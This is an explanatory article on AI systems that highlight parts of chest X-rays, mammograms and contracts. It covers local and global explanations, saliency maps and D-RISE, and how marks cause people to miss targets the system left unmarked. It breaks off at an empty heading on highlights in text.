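# Global and Local Explanations for AI Systems That Highlight Parts of Images and Texts

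## Highlighting systems, local explanations and global explanations

A highlighting system is an artificial intelligence (AI) program whose main output is a set of highlights on an image or a text, which may be boxes, outlines, colours or underlines. Each highlight marks a place that may deserve a closer look, such as a possible tumour in a scan, and a person makes the final judgement. The system can fail by marking something harmless (a false mark), which the person will see and can reject, or by leaving a real target unmarked (a miss), which the person may never notice.

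### An X-ray and a contract

Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program from a South Korean company, analyses chest X-rays. *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected* describes a hospital where the program has processed every frontal chest X-ray since March 2021. The doctor opens the original image together with a copy on which the program has drawn a contour around a suspected nodule, a small spot in the lung that may be an early cancer. The copy also shows an abbreviation for the type of finding and the program's abnormality score as a percentage. The contour helps the doctor decide whether the marked spot is a nodule, but the doctor must also decide whether the rest of the lung is clear.

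Contract review has the same structure. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) published *CUAD*, a dataset of 510 commercial contracts in which law students, supervised by lawyers, labelled 41 kinds of clause, such as the governing law and promises not to disparage the other party. They then trained language models to highlight the same passages. Some of the contracts are more than a hundred pages long, and a single kind of clause takes up about 0.25% of the text on average. A lawyer looking for the non-disparagement clause can read the few passages the model highlights and tell whether they are relevant. But to find out whether the model missed one, the lawyer would have to read the whole contract, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

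### From scores to marks

The model scores more candidate regions or passages than the user sees, because the software highlights only those that score above a threshold.

In the X-ray program, a neural network produces a separate map of the image and a score from 0 to 100% for each type of finding. According to *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules*, the contour appears only when the score is above a threshold. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* gives this threshold as 15%, a value at which an early version had found 95% of abnormalities in internal tests. A finding that scores 14% therefore gets no contour, just like one that scores 0%.

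For text the arithmetic is a little different. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, examined a public model trained on the CUAD contracts. The model works through a contract in overlapping windows and rates each position as the possible start and the possible end of the clause in question. The score of a candidate passage is

c = s + e − n

where s is the rating of its first position, e the rating of its last, and n the lowest rating that any window gave to the answer "no such clause here". The result is not a probability, and Tekin set a separate threshold for each kind of clause. The software also keeps only the 20 best candidates per question, so some passages drop out before the threshold applies.

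The table below shows invented scores for a small batch of X-rays that contains five real nodules. The model gave no score to the last nodule.

| Candidate | What it really is | Score | Threshold 50 | Threshold 15 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nodule | 91 | found | found | found |
| B | nodule | 64 | found | found | found |
| C | crossing ribs | 55 | false mark | false mark | false mark |
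| D | nodule | 38 | miss | found | found |
| E | blood vessel | 21 | hidden | false mark | false mark |
| F | nipple shadow | 17 | hidden | false mark | false mark |
| G | nodule | 8 | miss | miss | found |
| H | skin fold | 6 | hidden | hidden | false mark |
| I | nodule | none | miss | miss | miss |

Sensitivity is the fraction of real targets that the system marks. At a threshold of 50, the system marks two of the five nodules, so its sensitivity is 2/5, or 40%, with one false mark. At 15, sensitivity rises to 3/5 (60%) with three false marks, and at 5 to 4/5 (80%) with four. A doctor working at 15 sees six marks and can dismiss the three false ones by looking at them, but nodules G and I have no marks to check. A lower threshold would add a mark for G, but no threshold would add one for I, because I is not among the model's candidates.

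Makers of medical software tend to accept more false marks to reduce misses. Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, ran Lunit's program on 500 chest X-rays and measured a sensitivity of 96.2% for nodules, but the program reported 173 nodules where a senior radiologist reported 92. The true sensitivity may be lower, because the senior radiologist who set the standard worked from the same X-rays, could see the program's marks, and had no CT scans to check against. A nodule that both the radiologist and the program overlooked would not count as a miss.

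Tekin's results show how far a system can fall short of the target used to choose its thresholds. He chose thresholds on 62 contracts, aiming for a recall of 90% (recall is the usual word for sensitivity in work on text). For 12 of the 41 kinds of clause, even the lowest available threshold fell short of that. On 102 other contracts, the system recovered 2,172 of 2,643 relevant passages, or 82.2%, and missed 471. It also returned 24,272 candidates that matched nothing, although some of these are overlapping versions of one passage, so a lawyer would have somewhat less to read than 24,272 separate passages. The model is small and of an older design, and a better one would miss fewer relevant passages and return fewer false candidates. Other systems can also fall short of their targets, because developers always choose a threshold on one set of documents and users apply it to another.

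Some highlighting systems have no visible threshold. A general-purpose language model used to find things may return passages or boxes without scores. *A Simple Aerial Detection Baseline of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports that a model for locating objects in aerial images gives a category and a position but no confidence. In *ContractEval* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues gave 19 language models the CUAD contracts and told them to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". GPT 4.1 wrongly answered "no related clause" at a rate of 7.1%, and a compressed version of the open model Qwen3 8B did so at 30.6%. Google's small Gemma 3 4B never did, yet it had one of the lowest overall scores in the test, probably because it returned some passage almost every time. Such systems still trade misses against false marks, but users have no threshold they can adjust to change the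 balance.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation gives the reason for one output, such as why the program marked a particular spot, while a global explanation describes the system as a whole. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes why a system made a particular decision from how it works. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a review of experiments on people who decide with AI help, makes a similar distinction between information about a prediction and information about the model.

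Global explanations can contain two kinds of information. An explanation of model logic states how the AI reaches its outputs, for example which features matter most. A behaviour description states how well the AI performs on specific kinds of cases. The term "behaviour description" comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), whose examples include a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and a captioning program that often describes mountain climbing as skiing.

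Three invented statements about the X-ray program illustrate the difference. "This spot is round and has a sharp edge" would be a local explanation. "The model relies mainly on roundness and on contrast with the surrounding lung" would explain the program's logic. "The program marks 95 of 100 nodules in the open lung, but only 60 of 100 behind the heart" would describe its behaviour. A doctor who has read the last statement knows to look again behind the heart. The doctor might reach the same conclusion from the second statement, but only by working out which nodules lack roundness and contrast and where they tend to lie.

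Researchers differ on whether to call a behaviour description an explanation. Cabrera and colleagues distinguish behaviour descriptions from explainable AI, the research field concerned with making AI systems understandable to people. In their view, explainable AI addresses why a system produced an output, while behaviour descriptions address what outputs it tends to produce. Mueller and colleagues use the term more broadly and treat learning where a system is and isn't competent as part of understanding it globally. This broader usage is common, so participants in two experiments on "global explanations" may have seen entirely different things, and the failure of one kind of explanation is weak evidence against the other.

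### A highlight is not a saliency map

A coloured patch on an X-ray can be a system's output or an explanation of some other output. In a highlighting system, it is the output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software separately from software that recommends a diagnosis or sorts patients by urgency. Its *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers devices that "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention" to parts of an image.

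A saliency map, by contrast, explains a classifier's output. The classifier takes in the whole image and returns, say, "pneumonia, 87%". A further calculation then estimates which parts of the image influenced that number most, for instance by covering one region after another and recording how much the number changes, and the software overlays the result on the image in colour. The two can look alike. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* displayed the detections of Lunit's program in several ways, including a plain closed line and a heat map, which looks like a saliency map but shows what the program found.

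*Signature Activation* (2023) describes a hypothetical classifier that has learned to detect only moderate and severe lesions. The patient has one moderate lesion and one mild one. A map of what drove the classifier's decision highlights only the moderate lesion, so a doctor who reads the map as a list of findings may dismiss the mild lesion or miss it.

Saliency maps also locate things less accurately than systems trained to do so. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared eight saliency methods against networks trained to output locations. On pneumonia, the eight methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of marks that are correct) with recall. A detection network scored 0.596, not far above the best saliency method. Even when a map highlights a tumour accurately,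 that is little evidence that the classifier based its verdict on the tumour. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites a widely used set of brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside it, so a classifier may have used those parts too.

A saliency map can explain an individual highlight. D-RISE, the method in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), computes which parts of an image led a detector to draw a particular box. It can also compute a map for an object the detector missed. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the map showed that the network had still picked up the straps as a distinguishing feature. Someone must first specify where the missed object is, so this use of D-RISE suits a developer with labelled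 images but doesn't help a doctor who is unaware that anything was missed.

### Ziadeh and Knoche's survey

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, set out to find why experiments on explainable AI so often contradict one another. They suspected that researchers were comparing unlike tasks. Their search for evaluations of AI systems that help people interpret data and make decisions produced 144 papers. After dropping those with a technical focus they kept 37 user studies, which they sorted by who the users are, why they are analysing something and what they are analysing. (Elsewhere the survey counts 41 papers, and notes that only twelve of them tested the domain experts for whom the system was meant.)

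Under the last of these headings, the survey divides tasks into two kinds. In a data-driven task, the user analyses a structured table of variables, such as patients' blood pressure, age and prescriptions. In an information-driven task, the user searches text, images or video for something, such as an error in an essay or a tumour in a lung scan, and the AI helps by drawing attention to points of interest. Highlighting systems are used for information-driven tasks. Most of the survey is about data-driven tasks, and only a short passage gives advice on highlights.

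People can check a highlight by looking at it, so highlighting systems often come without local explanations. But users cannot tell from the highlights what the AI left unmarked, so they need a global explanation of what it can locate and what it will probably miss.

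## Why highlights usually come without a reason

Ziadeh and Knoche argue for leaving reasons out because the user can look at the marked place. If a doctor can see that a spot in the lung is round and has a sharp edge, a line of text describing this adds little. The survey also reports that experts depend less on local explanations than novices do, because they can often decide from the raw data.

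Predictions are harder to check than highlights. If a program predicts that a patient will not recover within a year, the doctor can't look that up in the patient's record. A list of the measurements that most influenced the prediction at least gives the doctor something to question. According to the survey, almost all experiments on explainable AI include some kind of local explanation, because users need one to decide whether to accept a recommendation.

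### Explanations as a means of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reaches the same conclusion through a more general theory of why explanations so rarely make a person and an AI together more accurate than the better of the two alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the AI's answer is correct. For a single decision, they argue, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

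Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A program reports whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it outputs only "yes", a person must either trust the program or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to a class of computer science problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, although a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

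If the question requires a comparison, showing one path may not be enough to check the answer. Suppose the maze has three exits and the program names the one with the shortest path. Drawing that path no longer helps much, because the person would also need to see the shortest paths to the other two exits. Highlights can have the same problem. A doctor can check the claim "there is a nodule here" by looking at the highlighted place, but to confirm "this is the most suspicious place on the slide", the doctor would have to compare it with the rest of the slide.

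Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. In five tasks the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either one alone. In the other 24 the explanation didn't let people check the answer, and in 21 of those the team failed to beat the better of the two. The teams in the remaining three succeeded, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so the table illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

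In one example, a program answers the question of where Einstein was born and highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted source. A person can confirm the answer by reading the highlight, because a single sentence can state a birthplace. In another example, a program classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, which praise the special effects. The review goes on to call the film terrible, so a person who reads only the highlights will accept a wrong answer. Checking this answer requires reading the whole review, because the verdict depends on all of it.

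A highlighting system mostly produces the first kind of highlight. The contour on the X-ray is a proposed answer and also shows where the evidence for it is. Such a highlight could even be called a local explanation, since *Verification-focused explanations*, a page in Microsoft's design toolkit, lists the drawn maze path and a quoted line from Wikipedia as examples. This extends Fok and Weld's theory a little, because they wrote about programs that recommend a decision, not programs that only mark places.

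### The systems the survey cites

Ziadeh and Knoche claim that many systems of this kind leave out local explanations, but most of the four works they cite as support fit the claim poorly.

*BreastScreening-AI* (Calisto, Santiago and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI assistant with 45 clinicians from nine institutions. With its help, false positives fell by 27% and false negatives by 4%, and clinicians needed three minutes less per patient. But the assistant's main output is a classification of the breast images, and a highlighted area would explain that classification. The researchers did not assume that looking is enough, since one of their aims was to find out whether clinicians need explanations.

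*Evaluating How Explainable AI Is Perceived in the Medical Domain* (Karagoz and colleagues, 2024) is a chest X-ray study about explanations, so it is an odd example of a system without them. The survey's table lists both this study and BreastScreening-AI among studies where the AI predicts a category. A third work, by Qu and colleagues (2023), concerns the categories a model predicts for medical articles, which are also verdicts.

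The survey's reason for omitting a local explanation is more likely to apply to TieVis, a dashboard by De Croon and colleagues (2021), than to the other three. TieVis displays dates and other information about time that software has extracted from clinical reports. This information is the output, so there is no diagnosis to explain, and a doctor who doubts a date can check the report.

The claim that highlights usually come without a reason is better supported than its citations suggest. Neither Lunit's X-ray program nor the models trained on the CUAD contracts give a reason with their highlights.

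### How software explains a box

Developers who want to explain a highlight do have methods for it. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* describes how D-RISE makes its maps without access to the inside of the detector. The method hides random parts of the image and observes whether the detector still finds the same object. The steps are:

1. Make a mask. The software takes a coarse grid, typically 16 by 16 cells, and switches each cell on or off with a probability of one half. It then enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, which softens the edges, and crops it at a random offset.
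2. Repeat this about 5,000 times, apply each mask to the image, and run the detector on every masked copy.
3. In each copy, find the proposed box that is most similar to the original one, and compute how similar it is.
4. Give each mask that similarity as its weight, and add up the weighted masks. Areas that were visible when the detection survived end up with high totals.

The similarity in the third step is a product:

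w = overlap × class similarity × objectness

The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity compares the detector's probabilities for each type of object with the original label. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the new box is to contain an object, and the software drops this factor for detectors that don't supply it. If, in one masked copy, the overlap is 0.8, the class similarity is 0.95 and the objectness is 0.9, the weight is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.68. Because the factors are multiplied, a box in the wrong place gets a low weight even if its label is right.

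A small invented example shows how the weights turn into a map. It divides an X-ray into three areas and uses three masks.

| Mask | Marked spot | Nearby rib | Far corner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | visible | hidden | 0.9 |
| 2 | visible | hidden | visible | 0.6 |
| 3 | hidden | visible | visible | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | |

Each total is the sum of the weights of the masks that left the area visible. The spot has the highest total. The rib scores higher than the far corner because the detector did better when it could use the rib. The totals are comparable because every area in this example is visible twice. Random masks show each area about equally often only when there are many of them, and *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that RISE, the method D-RISE builds on, depends heavily on the number of masks and how the software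 generates them. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes the same procedure with masks that blur parts of the image.

The maps can be surprising. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* shows that a detector relied on ski poles to find skis, and on the tap to find a sink, even though the tap lay outside the box. In another test, the researchers trained a detector on photographs in which a blue dot sat at the corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the map highlighted the dot. Such a map can help a developer repair the training data, but a user can see that the box contains no hydrant and reject it without a map.

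### What a map adds to a box

The computing time is easier to establish than the benefits. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for one common detector and 170 seconds for another, on a graphics processor that was a few years old in 2020. Current hardware is faster, but the detector must still run thousands of times to produce the map, compared with once to produce the boxes. The time does not grow much with the number of boxes, because the same masked copies of the image are used for all of them.

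Other methods are quicker but require access to the network's internals, because they trace an output back through the network to the pixels that influenced it. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit built on such methods. For each detected object, it computes one map for the label and one for each of the four coordinates of its box, so ten boxes would come with fifty maps. To reduce the clutter, it can merge the maps for all the objects into a single picture, in one of four styles.

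In the user study, 52 people, including researchers, students, engineers and office secretaries, each viewed three pictures and chose the most understandable of the four styles for each one. Of the 156 answers, 89 (57%) were for a style that draws a polygon around the important pixels, and 18 were for "none of the methods". In most cases with more than nine detections, or more than three overlapping ones, participants chose "none". In these styles, a chest X-ray with two marks would be manageable, but a heavily marked image or a student's essay with thirty underlined errors would not.

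Padmanabhan and colleagues compared maps with other maps. Neither their study nor the user test of D-RISE measured whether people judge a box more accurately when it comes with a map. In the D-RISE test, 32 people saw maps from a strong and a weak detector for 242 objects that both had identified correctly. They preferred the strong detector's map in 50.2% of answers and the weak detector's in 27.4%. So the maps convey something about the detector's overall quality, but the test can't show whether a map helps people reject wrong detections, because it included none.

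One example in *DExT* suggests why the benefit to users may be small. A detector labels a dog as a cat, and the map appears to show a long tail that the dog doesn't have. The map may explain the error, but anyone who looks at the photograph can already see that the animal is a dog.

A small study of doctors supports this. In *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) watched eight pathologists use Impetus, a tool that draws boxes on very large images of tissue to suggest where to look for tumour cells. An optional colour map showed the values the software had used to place the boxes. The pathologists did not find the map useful, and one called the two displays "redundant". The boxes already showed them where to look, and the map took extra effort to navigate and interpret.

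### When looking is not enough

The same pathologists also provide the best evidence against the argument. They liked having the boxes as a starting point, but often could not tell why the software had chosen a region, even though they had between one and 43 years of experience and were looking directly at it. One found a box "a little bit random". Another noticed that the software was picking areas of fat and began to guess at the reason.

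Pathologists could not judge a box in Impetus just by looking inside it, because it marked unusual tissue, which was not necessarily a tumour. The software divided the slide into small patches, compared their features and boxed the two largest clusters of unusual ones. After the first round, it also took into account patches the model was uncertain about. A pathologist who found only fat in a box could not tell whether the software had made a mistake or had correctly marked something unusual but harmless. Whether tissue was unusual depended on the rest of the slide, just as whether a path was the shortest in the maze with three exits depended on the other paths.

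Gu and colleagues told the participants at the start that the boxes marked visual outliers, and all of them said they understood. But this general description did not answer their questions about particular boxes. The researchers therefore recommend giving reasons specific to the slide. A pathologist could click on a box to see the region next to samples from unmarked parts of the slide, along with the features that distinguish it. The researchers advise showing this only on request, because showing it by default would slow down the reading that the boxes are meant to speed up.

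To check a highlight by looking, the user must also be able to recognise what it marks. Fok and Weld make this a condition of their theory, since even the drawn maze path helps only someone who knows what counts as a valid path. An experienced radiologist may see at once that a contour surrounds a nipple shadow, while a student sees a pale spot they can't identify. Similarly, a writer who misplaced a comma because they don't know the rule may not see what is wrong when it is underlined. A short reason would help these users.

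Evidence from mammography fits this. In a simulation described on the website OC Academy, Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice, which in some cases had been altered by one step on the standard scale of suspicion. The researchers measured automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. According to *AI can mislead radiologists*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope, the least experienced readers made biased decisions in 41.7% of the altered cases without explanations and in 20.0% when they also saw heat maps. Even with heat maps, the most experienced readers made biased decisions in about one in six altered cases.

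These rates are rough because they come from six readers. The advice was also a verdict on the mammogram, and the heat maps showed readers where to check it. The result is therefore good evidence that explaining verdicts helps inexperienced readers, but weaker evidence that it helps to add a reason to a mark that already shows where to look.

### Written reasons and quoted evidence

Language models can write a sentence of justification for every passage they mark, which removes much of the technical difficulty of giving reasons. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used a fact-checking assistant to study how such justifications affect the reader's judgement. The assistant splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects relevant quotations, explains why each claim is accurate or not, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

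The researchers could switch these parts on and off. They ran ten versions of the experiment, with about 72 people in each, and focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences, while people working without it were right on 69.3%, so participants who saw its verdicts had good reason to keep their own judgement.

Accuracy rose most, to 73.3%, when people saw only the search results and the selected quotations. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people with the quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse, scoring 64.0% compared with 61.5%, though that difference is too small to be reliable.

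Adding the written reasons and the verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the assistant was right, the highest of any version. Where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have done alone, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The reasons may not have caused the losses by themselves. Neither the overall verdict alone nor the versions without any verdict caused a statistically significant loss. Losses appeared when the overall verdict came with either the reasons or a confidence score.

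A selected quotation works much like a highlight because it directs the reader to a passage and leaves the judgement to them. The result supports the usual design of highlighting systems, at least for people who can assess what they read. It also suggests that a system can add a reason safely by giving material the user can check and withholding the conclusion. For instance, an X-ray program could show an earlier image of the same spot instead of saying that the spot looks malignant.

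The benefit did not last into a later round with the same pool of participants, who had more practice by then. Unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with reasons, verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy. People who use a highlighting system at work are usually well practised, so the later round may represent them better.

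Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar danger with a different design. Their assistant offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. The tasks ranged from answering factual questions to spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI systems. On questions that the model had answered wrongly on its own, groups of three people were right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. On questions it had answered correctly, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with help. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, which hid that people were catching fewer of the model's errors.

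Offering alternative answers did little to keep people from being misled. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The comparison is observational, and Shi and colleagues did not test the candidates without their rationales, so the answers may have misled people more than the rationales did.

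### A reason needs a mark

Better reasons would not help the doctor find nodules that the system misses. A local explanation applies to a particular output, such as a contour around a nodule. When the system misses a nodule, it draws no contour, so the doctor has nothing to click on for an explanation.

The maze has the same asymmetry. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the person knows that this path is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. Similarly, someone who dismisses every mark on an X-ray has not checked the rest of the lung.

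One pathologist who used Impetus asked, "Am I supposed to assume the rest of it is normal?" When the software predicted with high confidence that a slide contained no tumour, the pathologists tended to examine the slide by hand anyway. A pathologist can confirm a positive result by looking at a single group of tumour cells, but has to check the entire slide to confirm a negative one.

Some explanations do cover a little of what the system left unmarked, although D-RISE can map a missed object only after someone has found it. Gu and colleagues suggest that when the software calls a slide negative, it should still display the five regions with the strongest signs of tumour, even though all of them fall below the threshold. In the invented batch of X-rays from the previous section, such a list could include nodule G but not nodule I, which had no score.

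## How highlights affect what people find in the unmarked parts

A doctor who has dismissed every mark on an X-ray still has to search the rest of the lung, and the marks can make that search less thorough. An omission error is a person's failure to notice something because an aid did not point to it. A doctor who misses an unmarked nodule has therefore made an omission error only if they would have found it without the aid. The nodules that the aid misses are often faint, and doctors working without it overlook many of them too. Researchers therefore have to measure omission errors by comparing how often people find the same unmarked targets with and without highlights.

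### How marks change a search

People search images less thoroughly than they think, even without an aid. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) notes that people can rarely check every item in a scene and don't clearly remember where they have looked. In an experiment in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, people examined a scene for three seconds and were then poor at reporting where their eyes had rested. A radiologist may therefore think they have searched a whole lung when they have not.

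People also have to decide when to stop searching, and they stop sooner when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As targets became rarer, people stopped searching each image sooner and wanted more evidence before reporting a target. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show a cancer, so radiologists work under the conditions that produce the most misses.

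A highlight adds to these problems because it draws the eye. Kunar suggests that people may be unable to ignore a bright outline that appears together with the image, so it influences them before they have formed their own judgement. People may also stop searching once they have checked the marks. Moher and colleagues link stopping early to how relevant a cue is to the task, as their paper's title indicates. A mark that often points to a cancer is highly relevant to someone searching for cancers.

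People can also take the absence of a mark as a sign that there is nothing to find. This inference is often reasonable. In Kunar's experiments, for example, 100 of the 1,000 mammograms that each participant searched in each condition contained a cancer.

| | With cancer | Without cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image has a mark | 80 | 225 | 26% |
| Image has no mark | 20 | 675 | 3% |

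Someone who assumed that every unmarked image was clear would be right 97% of the time but would still overlook 20 of the 100 cancers. In another 20 images, the mark was in the wrong place, so the cancer was unmarked there too. Assuming that unmarked images are clear becomes more reasonable as a system gets more accurate, but it still fails whenever the system misses something.

In a laboratory study by Drew and colleagues, which Kunar also describes, people used cues to search for a letter T among Ls. Incorrect cues did more harm when Ts were rare than when they were common. Most experiments with radiologists use sets of images in which cancers are common, so they may underestimate the harm in everyday screening, where they are rare.

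### Mammograms with unmarked cancers

Much of the evidence on omission errors comes from breast screening, because radiologists there have worked with marks for more than twenty years. The older software that makes these marks is usually called computer-aided detection, or CAD. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) gave 120 mammograms to 19 radiologists from the screening programme in Tuscany. Screening had originally passed all 120 as negative, but 31 of the women developed a cancer within two years. The radiologists read the set once without help, then again one or two weeks later with paper printouts of the software's marks.

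The software left 16 of the 31 cancers unmarked. Each of the 19 radiologists read all 16, which made 304 readings. They reported a suspicion in 77 of these readings when they worked alone, but in only 31 when they had the printouts. So in at least 46 readings, a radiologist who had suspected a cancer when working alone no longer reported it when the printout left it unmarked.

Ciatto and colleagues published a more favourable result, in which the marks raised sensitivity from 32.2% (190 of 589 cancer readings) to 42.1% (248). But they counted every cancer that a radiologist had reported in the first reading as found in the second too, reasoning that marks are supposed to add suspicions and never remove them. Subtracting the 46 lost reports from 248 leaves at most 202, or 34.3%, which eliminates most of the gain from the marks.

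The 46 lost reports may overstate the harm, because 15 of the 16 unmarked cancers showed only minimal signs, which even an expert could see clearly only in hindsight. Without help, the radiologists detected 22.3% of cancers of this kind, not far above the 16.9% of healthy women they would have recalled for tests. Some of the 77 suspicions were probably lucky guesses, which the radiologists dropped when the software did not mark the same area.

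*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also found a large drop, using a current program. The experiment tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined the same 60 six weeks later with marks from Lunit's software, which highlighted any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. Forty of the mammograms showed a cancer, and the researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed.

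The readers' median sensitivity on those 14 cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six.

Readers may have become less willing to report anything in the second round, which could explain some of this fall in sensitivity and would also reduce false alarms. The set included 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, and readers correctly cleared 39% of them with the AI, compared with 21% before. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, on which the software displayed three marks. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. No group read the cases twice without AI, so the experiment can't separate such a shift from the effect of the marks.

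The eye tracking showed much smaller changes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one place) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. A slightly less active search seems unlikely to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. Readers probably looked at some of the lost cancers and dismissed them, as the radiologists in Tuscany seem to have done. This is a guess, because fixations per second do not show where readers looked.

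Taib and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds with the danger of misses in mind, because readers can dismiss false marks. According to AuntMinnie, they also warn against showing more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Lowering the threshold to reduce misses adds marks, so following both recommendations would require a better model.

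### Experiments that found no clear loss

Du-Crow and colleagues (2019) tested whether people search less carefully because they expect the software to catch what they overlook. *Current Available Computer-Aided Detection Catches Cancer but Requires a Human Operator* (Saenz Rios, Movva and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in this study found significantly more of the targets the software marked when they could see the marks. For targets the software left unmarked, how many they found did not differ significantly with and without the software.

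The eye movements in the same experiment suggest that people did search less. According to Kunar, participants first looked at the image without marks, and during that time they covered less of it than people who expected no marks. So participants relied on the software before they had seen any of its output. Searching less may have caused no measurable loss because people skipped areas where they would have found little anyway. There may also have been a loss too small for the experiment to detect.

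In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found a similar change in radiologists reading mammograms. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the cancers and covered less of the breast, yet they became more accurate. So a narrower search can be worthwhile overall if the system is usually right. But overall accuracy combines the cancers the AI marked with those it missed, so a gain on the first group can hide a loss on the second.

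Marks on chest X-rays have led radiologists to search more of the lung. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, 2026) showed three radiologists 180 X-rays, first with boxes marking possible nodules and at least two weeks later without them. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate a program that is right 80% of the time. When a box was correct, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lung than without the boxes.

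Those measurements cover only the X-rays on which the box was right. The radiologists also saw every X-ray with boxes first, so they may have taken longer partly because the task was new. The 12 X-rays that had a nodule but no box are more useful for studying omission errors. The table shows how many of these nodules each radiologist found, and how many of the 48 healthy X-rays without a box they correctly called clear.

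| | Unmarked nodules found, boxes on | Unmarked nodules found, boxes off | Healthy X-rays cleared, boxes on | Healthy X-rays cleared, boxes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 47 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 of 48 | 46 of 48 |

Radiologist 2 seems to have treated a missing box as proof that the lung was clear. As a result, the radiologist made almost no mistakes on healthy X-rays but missed ten of the twelve unmarked nodules. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, with a median of about 5 seconds on correctly boxed X-rays, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for the other two.

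The other two radiologists found slightly more unmarked nodules with the boxes switched on, but also reported more nodules that did not exist. They may simply have been more suspicious in the first session. With only three readers and twelve X-rays, the experiment cannot show how common each response is. But it does show that an average can mislead, because the total number of unmarked nodules found fell only from 20 to 17 of 36 readings, even though one radiologist missed most of those they could find without the boxes.

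### Highlights in text

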